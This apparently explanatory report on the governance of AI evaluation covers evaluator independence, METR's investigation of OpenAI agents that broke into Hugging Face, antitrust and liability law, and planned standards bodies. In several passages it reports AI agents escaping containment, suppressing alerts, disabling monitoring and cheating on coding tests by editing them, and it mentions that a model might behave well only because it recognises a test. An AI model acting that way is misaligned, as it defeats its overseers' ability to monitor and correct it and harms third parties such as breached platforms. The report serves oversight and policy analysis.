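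AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. It also calls for several evaluating organizations at each company and protection from retaliation over unflattering findings. Companies would be allowed to redact text only within a time limit and only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and customers' privacy.

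AEF-1 and the letter cover the relationship between the evaluator and the company, so neither would make it easier to compare the cheating rates that two evaluators report.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and they published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

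Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

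The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, partly because METR had pointed out gaps in the data. The extra time mattered because, until the third visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They had also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a joint project, until they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

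The investigators could not check several important things:

- They could not run the internal model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
- They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves.
- The agreed scope left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good.

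The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyze training data. In the Hugging Face case, METR could run only the less important of the two main models, and training was out of scope.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is good evidence against a large gap in the transcripts, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check would miss anything absent from both.

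The investigators also had more material than they could read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, if OpenAI had allowed its data to leave the company.

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could publicly describe the scope and terms of the work, but kept the right to redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions about the text. METR stood by its conclusions, and wrote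 that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to those conclusions without a note in the report.

These limits affect some findings much more than others. The investigators could follow the agents' actions through thousands of messages, so their account of the events is fairly solid. They had little chance to learn why OpenAI's training produced agents that behaved this way, which someone designing an alignment test would most want to know.

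### Fear of leaks

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. An evaluator that works for several developers is also an attractive target for thieves, and each developer may worry that its secrets will reach a rival through the evaluator.

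In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, someone systematically probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

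According to Brundage and colleagues, developers' own security has also failed, with thieves stealing research secrets from at least two frontier companies. The same researchers suggest that evaluators work on company premises or monitored company devices, or that only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material. A more technical option is a secure computing environment that hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

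Evaluators also need to keep some material secret, because a private test for cheating loses most of its value once a developer trains on it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, store or train on test material without the evaluator's consent.

### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but an evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

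Other professions limit this risk by capping the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client, typically at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that such a cap would work for frontier AI, and the small number of developers supports their view. An evaluator whose clients all pay the same needs at least ten of them to meet a 10% cap. The Future of Life Institute graded only nine companies in its latest index, so a specialist that audited all nine would still need other work or a higher cap.

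Refusing payment does not fully solve the problem, because evaluators also need access. Bak-Coleman, a researcher critical of the whole arrangement, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Bak-Coleman also finds that AEF-1's employment rules overlook recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The lack of a rule on job offers made during an evaluation is probably the most serious of these gaps, since a frontier company can easily outbid a nonprofit, and it would also be one of the easiest to close.

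METR's work with Anthropic is some evidence that an evaluator in this position can still disagree with a company. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this assessment while Anthropic held redaction rights. One mild disagreement can't show how METR would handle a finding that threatened a major release.

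### Ties to companies and to effective altruism

Critics also object to the evaluators themselves. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and lacks real independence, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

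The political objection is partly about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) links many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members to this funding and describes people moving between the evaluators, the donors and the AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

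METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well placed to test its models. Their point about skill is fair, but it doesn't remove the conflicts of interest.

The two complaints imply opposite errors. Friends at a company might make an evaluator too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is extremely dangerous might make it too harsh. If an evaluator has both, different readers will dismiss different findings, so the two don't balance out. A company could blame a bad score on ideology, and a skeptical customer could attribute a good score to friendship.

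The alternatives also have problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which would give fierce competitors access to each other's secrets. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Contractors such as Booz Allen already test AI for clients, and Anthropic has brought in the consultancy Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. Large firms have fewer ties to effective altruism, but they may want other business from the companies they check. The AI Evaluator Forum would rule out an evaluator with significant business of that kind.

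### Proposed remedies

Pooled funding would break the financial link between a developer and its evaluator. Companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would distribute the money. Kalkar and colleagues examine how such a fund might work without burdening taxpayers, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one body handle both funding and accreditation. The fund would also have to assign the evaluators, because a company that picked its own could pick a lenient one and still have the fund pay. Brundage and colleagues would require audits at AAL-3 and above to be paid for by a source other than the audited company, but not audits at the levels they recommend today.

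Accreditation would let buyers and governments recognize a competent evaluator without investigating its staff themselves. Several American states are trying a version of this with independent verification organizations, licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. A state agency in California will designate these organizations under a law passed in September 2026, but developers don't have to use one. Connecticut has a pilot program for up to five. Kalkar and colleagues argue that these organizations should not decide which risks deserve regulation. Having someone else choose what to test would partly answer the complaint about effective altruism, because the evaluator's own view of the danger would matter less.

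A cooling-off period would require people to wait before moving between a company and its auditor, in either direction. It would also shrink the pool of available experts in a field that already has too few. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could instead do narrow technical jobs within a larger audit, while the lead auditor holds no shares in the company. They also want legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith.

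Developers have begun to offer outside evaluators more access. In October, Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same in September, and in November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Either company could presumably end these arrangements.

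More access also won't give evaluators an agreed way to judge what they find. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Evaluators then have to rely on their own judgment, and the public has to trust them personally, so their friends, donors and beliefs matter a great deal. A precise shared test would leave them less to decide. If a written rule fixes the prompt, the number of runs and the definition of cheating, an accountant, a defense contractor and an effective altruist should all get about the same cheating rate from the same model. Because such a test would make the evaluator's identity less important, developers don't have to wait for a perfectly trusted evaluator before agreeing on one.

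## Competition law and fear of lawsuits

A shared test requires an agreement between competitors, and competition law prohibits some such agreements. Company lawyers also have to consider that a bad score could become evidence in a lawsuit.

### When an agreement on testing is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Under the per se rule, competitors that agree to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually break the law whatever their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

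Safety is a weaker defense in antitrust cases than an engineer might expect. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that defendants can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A shared test is easier to defend because it gives buyers results they can compare.

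Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can still defend an agreement if they prove that it brings benefits such as technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of those benefits, that the restrictions are necessary, and that enough competition remains. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, companies are free to ignore it, and access to it is on fair terms.

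In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission did not object to the companies' joint work on technical standards, such as a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By analogy, AI developers could lawfully agree on how to measure cheating, but not to stop reducing it once the rate reaches 5%.

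Four kinds of cooperation on testing carry different risks:

| Cooperation | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a test method | Low | Each company still decides what to sell and when |
| Sharing results | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Early results can reveal a rival's product plans |
| Requiring a test before release | Moderate | Companies give up some control over launches, and the test could shut out a rival |
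| Agreeing to delay release | High | Courts may treat it as a restriction of output |

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks that courts would probably uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports. The risk of a pause depends on how developers arrange it. Felstead compares four versions of a scheme, proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work after a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities:

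- If each developer decides alone, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If developers sign a contract to pause together, there is a considerable risk that a court would condemn it under the per se rule.
- If each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails, the effect may still be a joint restriction. An independent auditor and an objective test would at least give them an argument for the rule of reason.
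- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Developers can therefore solve their coordination problem at little legal risk by announcing a common method. Free riding is harder to prevent, because a binding agreement to withhold products that fail the evaluation carries the most legal risk unless a government requires it.

### The Hydrolevel case

Companies can also use a standard against a rival. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how this happened with a safety code for boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, relies heavily on volunteers from industry and government to write its codes. Its boiler code, which 46 states had adopted, required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low.

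McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971, an important customer switched to a new design from Hydrolevel. The new device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that surging or bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

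The reply implied that a time delay was unsafe, although a device with a delay could still cut off the fuel in time if it was placed high enough. McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. Hydrolevel complained, and in 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays. Customers remained wary. After a newspaper story in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter, and commended him for being forthright. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

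The Supreme Court held ASME itself liable. Customers had believed the reply because it appeared to come from ASME, so it didn't matter whether ASME had approved the scheme or stood to gain from it. The Court reasoned that a standards body liable only for conduct it had approved would have an incentive to learn as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing.

A committee running the coding-agent test would face similar questions of interpretation. Suppose a new company's agent edits a faulty test and immediately tells the user. If the person who decides whether this counts as cheating works for a rival, one unofficial email from that person could drive away the new company's customers. A standards body can reduce this risk by having several people with no stake in the answer review each interpretation, and by letting the affected company appeal. ASME changed its procedures in response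 to the lawsuit. But careful procedures cost money, and losing a single antitrust suit could ruin a small nonprofit, since successful plaintiffs normally receive three times their losses.

### Partial protection for standards bodies

Congress reduced this risk in 2004 by extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law that encourages joint research, to organizations that develop standards. Courts must judge these organizations' standards work under the rule of reason. An organization that notifies the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages, and it may recover its lawyers' fees if it wins.

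The protection covers the organization but not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, the organization must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body controlled by a few frontier developers might not qualify, which could matter for the industry body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies can get similar protection for a joint research venture, including one that tests models, but the act excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or distribute their products. It would probably cover developers who design and run a coding-agent test together, but not their agreement to withhold agents that fail. It might not cover a rule against selling untested agents either.

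### Is antitrust a real barrier or an excuse?

Felstead concedes that genuine safety cooperation may not violate current law, but argues that uncertainty about the law is enough to discourage it. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines had offered "safety zones" for collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less, or for research that at least three other independent efforts could replace. Frontier developers would often have struggled to meet either condition.

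Felstead wants Congress to amend the research act to allow safety pauses that are transparent, time-limited and open to review. Felstead also favors the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that borrows from a 2015 law letting companies exchange information about cyber threats. The bill would exempt information or assistance that companies share to prevent, investigate or mitigate a frontier model risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

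The federal agencies were revising their guidelines by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", which implies that the companies want to keep out competitors. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

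The best evidence that the barrier is real is a September lawsuit alleging that four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Private plaintiffs can bring such cases even if the government approves of the cooperation, and the damages could be large. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each, their losses over six months would be $120 million, and triple damages would be $360 million.

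*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) takes the opposite view and calls the request for an exemption a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 without any exemption. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a plan, but when Felstead wrote, frontier developers had apparently never done so. Felstead suggests that they may fear a refusal to answer, which would leave them more exposed. Even a favorable answer would describe only the department's present intentions. Still, a request limited to a common prompt and grader would be a fairly easy way to find out whether the department would sue.

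Antitrust law is therefore a good explanation for why developers have not jointly promised to delay unsafe products. It is a poor explanation for why they have no shared test method, because a developer can publish its prompts and harness, or adopt an outside evaluator's test, without making any agreement with its rivals.

### A test result as evidence

Developers have another legal reason to hesitate, which applies even to a test they adopt alone. In negligence cases, American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution and

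B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that better containment for a coding agent costs $500,000, and that without it there is a 1% chance of $100 million in damage. The expected loss is $1 million, so the company should pay for the containment. A company that never tested the agent can argue that it had no reason to think the risk was as high as 1%. A company whose own tests produced that figure can't.

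A shared standard could make a bad result more damaging in court. A jury would have little basis for judging a 12% cheating rate on a private test, but it could easily understand the comparison if every developer used the same test and the others scored 2%.

Keeping the results private offers only limited protection. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general asked OpenAI for all materials on how it keeps its evaluations safe, and on any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards during testing. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. A manager who reads about such actions could conclude that it is safer not to run a test that might raise concerns, or not to record those concerns.

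Written safety commitments also create legal risk, because California's Senate Bill 53 makes developers' safety frameworks binding. Fortune (2026) reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that commits to a specific test and pass mark therefore takes on a legal duty that it could avoid with a vaguer framework.

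### The November 2026 lawsuits

On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits allege that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

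Four days after the nonprofits filed, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants court-ordered changes, repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

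Bonta also uses OpenAI's publications against it. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he cited a company report that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and later OpenAI research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published since the break-in.

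Both suits remain allegations, so they show how plaintiffs might use a company's safety findings but not whether courts will accept the argument. California's suit is more relevant to evaluation standards because it relies on incidents during testing, while the nonprofits rely heavily on general warnings. California also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, so its case should not be read as a punishment for openness.

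### Liability for not testing

Plaintiffs can also sue a company for testing too little. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week. A recognized standard would help such plaintiffs, because they could point to a specific test that a careful developer would have run. It would also help a developer that ran the test properly and acted on the result, since following an accepted standard is evidence of reasonable care.

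The absence of a standard is not a complete defense either. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboat crews without working radios missed weather warnings and lost two barges in a storm. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but the court held these owners responsible. A whole industry can be careless, so a developer can't rely on its rivals' failure to test as a defense.

Fear of lawsuits probably makes it harder to start a shared testing standard, but could help sustain one once most developers have adopted it. When almost nobody uses a test, a company that runs it creates a record that can be used against it in court, while few plaintiffs would think to blame a company for not running it. Once most developers use the test, a company that doesn't would have to explain why to a jury, which gives it a reason to adopt the test too.

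### Safe harbors

A safe harbor, a legal rule that protects people who meet certain conditions, could make it less risky to be among the first to test. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which people are harmed and nobody is held responsible.

American courts already have a narrow rule with a similar purpose. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, the victim generally can't use the improvement to prove that the company was negligent, because otherwise companies might leave dangers in place. The rule doesn't cover tests the company ran before the accident.

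A legislature could extend the idea to developers that run a recognized test, report the result and act on it. If a coding agent cheated in 30% of runs and the developer fixed the problem before release, plaintiffs could not use the 30% figure to prove fault. A developer that released the agent unchanged would lose the protection.

The protection should cover the testing, not the product. If passing the test gave a developer immunity, the developer could escape liability for harm later caused by a model that had behaved well only because it recognized the test. Developers would also have a strong reason to lobby for an easy test.

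## Rival bodies that want to write the standard

A safe harbor for developers that run a recognized test would need some body to recognize the test. At least seven bodies have a claim to that role, and none appears to have published a standard for measuring how often a coding agent cheats.

### What a standards body needs

A standards body needs expertise, speed, legitimacy and members who will comply, but improving one often weakens another. The people who know most about cheating by unreleased models work for the companies that build them, so a committee of these experts can look self-interested. Adding governments, customers and academics would make the committee more legitimate but slower. A strict standard may also drive away the companies with the worst scores.

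Suppose a draft standard needs unanimous approval and each member has an independent 90% chance of accepting it. Three members would all accept it 73% of the time, ten members 35% of the time, and forty members about 1% of the time. Real bodies seldom require unanimity, and their members negotiate. But negotiation takes time, and the easiest compromise is to remove wording someone dislikes. This can seriously weaken a cheating test, because the result can depend almost entirely on the prompt.

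*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write standards together. It uses "responsiveness" to mean the ability to keep up with changes in AI.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries, mostly US allies, and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
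| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A global membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the existing global body is indeed slow. That body is SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It can work only on proposals its members have approved, and ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years.

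Traditional standard-setting procedures often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so test tasks that a committee picked at the start could be too easy for the leading models by publication. The ITU also warns that such procedures struggle with value-laden questions across different legal systems, and how heavily to penalize a refusal is one such question.

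### The seven bodies

| Body | Who takes part | Publications | Alignment tests | Must anyone comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined later | Early best practices, a taxonomy of evaluations, a report on outside assessment | No separate category for cheating tests | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government staff, with testing agreements with five developers | Its parent agency, NIST, has issued evaluation guidance, NIST AI 800-2 | Its agreements focus on cyberattacks and weapons | No |
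| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Best-practice guidance for evaluators, July 2026 | Left out for now | No |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National delegations with equal votes | Standards on terminology, risk, management systems, impact assessment and auditors | No dedicated standard | Only if a law or contract requires it |
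| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | National standards organizations and their experts | Working on standards to support the EU's AI Act | The focus is on matters such as risk management and human oversight | No, but following a standard the EU has formally accepted creates a legal presumption of compliance |
| Appia Foundation | OpenAI is a founder; the Linux Foundation is the host | Plans open specifications for assessors | Not specified | No |
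| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | None reported as of late September 2026 | Undecided, though the original proposal included tests for deception | Reportedly not |

CAISI has the best access to unreleased American models of any body in the table, but it has no legal power to demand that access. The AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists CAISI's voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked at Anthropic, and that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months.

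SC 42 has published the most formal standards, but they cover how an organization manages AI. The AI Governance Handbook describes its best-known one, ISO/IEC 42001, as a management standard against which companies can be certified. A developer could earn the certificate without measuring how often its coding agent edits the user's tests. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, which limits who can read and criticize them.

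The Appia Foundation is meant to help assessors apply standards that other bodies have written. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a plan to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria, so that an assessment in one country can be reused in another. This would help most with compliance checking, but nobody has yet written a propensity standard that Appia could turn into criteria.

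### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

In June 2026, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

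On July 14, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a federally overseen standards body, funded mostly by industry and modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. It would work as follows:

- The body would choose benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models.
- Developers would voluntarily submit those models up to 30 days before release.
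- The tests would cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tests of agents could also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
- The body would update the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write private ones that developers could not train on.
- Once the procedure had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

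Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. The proposal would have given an alignment test consequences, but Hassabis did not suggest the pass mark for deception that such a test would need. A 30-day limit would also leave little time to look for rare behavior.

The idea quickly gained support across the industry. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed it, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. Amodei had called for a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind disagreed mainly about who should hold the authority. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits of compliance and a precise timetable for making the tests mandatory.

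Most accounts of what followed rely on unnamed sources. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft executive order and described it. The order had stalled by late August.

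Accounts differ on why it failed. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes it to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both could be true, since the two executives may have influenced officials.

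On September 4, Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that Zuckerberg had called Trump about the proposed regulator. Duprey (2026) writes in *Gang of 3* that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk separately called the White House in the week before September 17. If Duprey's dates are right, those calls came after the order had stalled, so they could have helped to end it but did not cause the original delay. Musk's involvement is also hard to reconcile with the praise in July.

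On September 14, Huang told a conference that predictions of AI destroying humanity were irresponsible and unscientific. Huang might oppose a new regulator for that reason, but the statement isn't evidence of what Huang told the president.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three developers were discussing such a body before September 12, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

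On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, again from unnamed sources, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. According to 李's summary, the White House had told the companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

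SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The last is the closest to a shared alignment evaluation, although the reports don't mention a test for cheating or deception. Members of the working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, describes the planned standards as voluntary, and Stan notes that nobody had set out any enforcement powers.

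The names discussed for senior posts reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led President Biden's science office. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. The companies had not contacted everyone under discussion, so the names are weak evidence about who would run SAFA.

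At the end of September, SAFA was still a plan. Its founders had not decided who could join, and news reports mentioned no draft standard and no penalty for companies that broke the rules.

### Objections to the planned authority

The most common objection is that SAFA would let the leading companies write their own rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has an obvious interest as a competitor, but people outside the industry have made similar arguments. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that developers should contribute expertise but that standards must be mandatory and ultimately set by a government. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026)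 recommends accepting an earlier offer by AI companies to share standard-setting with governments, on condition that governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

In July, Hassabis proposed to address this by having the federal government oversee the body and giving independent experts a majority of the seats on its board. The September plan dropped federal oversight, and it is unclear whether it kept the independent majority. The companies can fairly reply that they went ahead alone because the government didn't provide the oversight they wanted, but that gives a skeptical customer no more reason to trust the result.

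Independent appointees could also have conflicts of interest. The reported candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Both are well qualified, but SAFA would set the requirements for auditors, and METR might want to become one.

According to 李, the working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round, though a model that reached the capability threshold could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry feared that this would create a barrier to entry, because an open-weight developer could spend a year building a frontier model and then find that its closed competitors had already written the rules.

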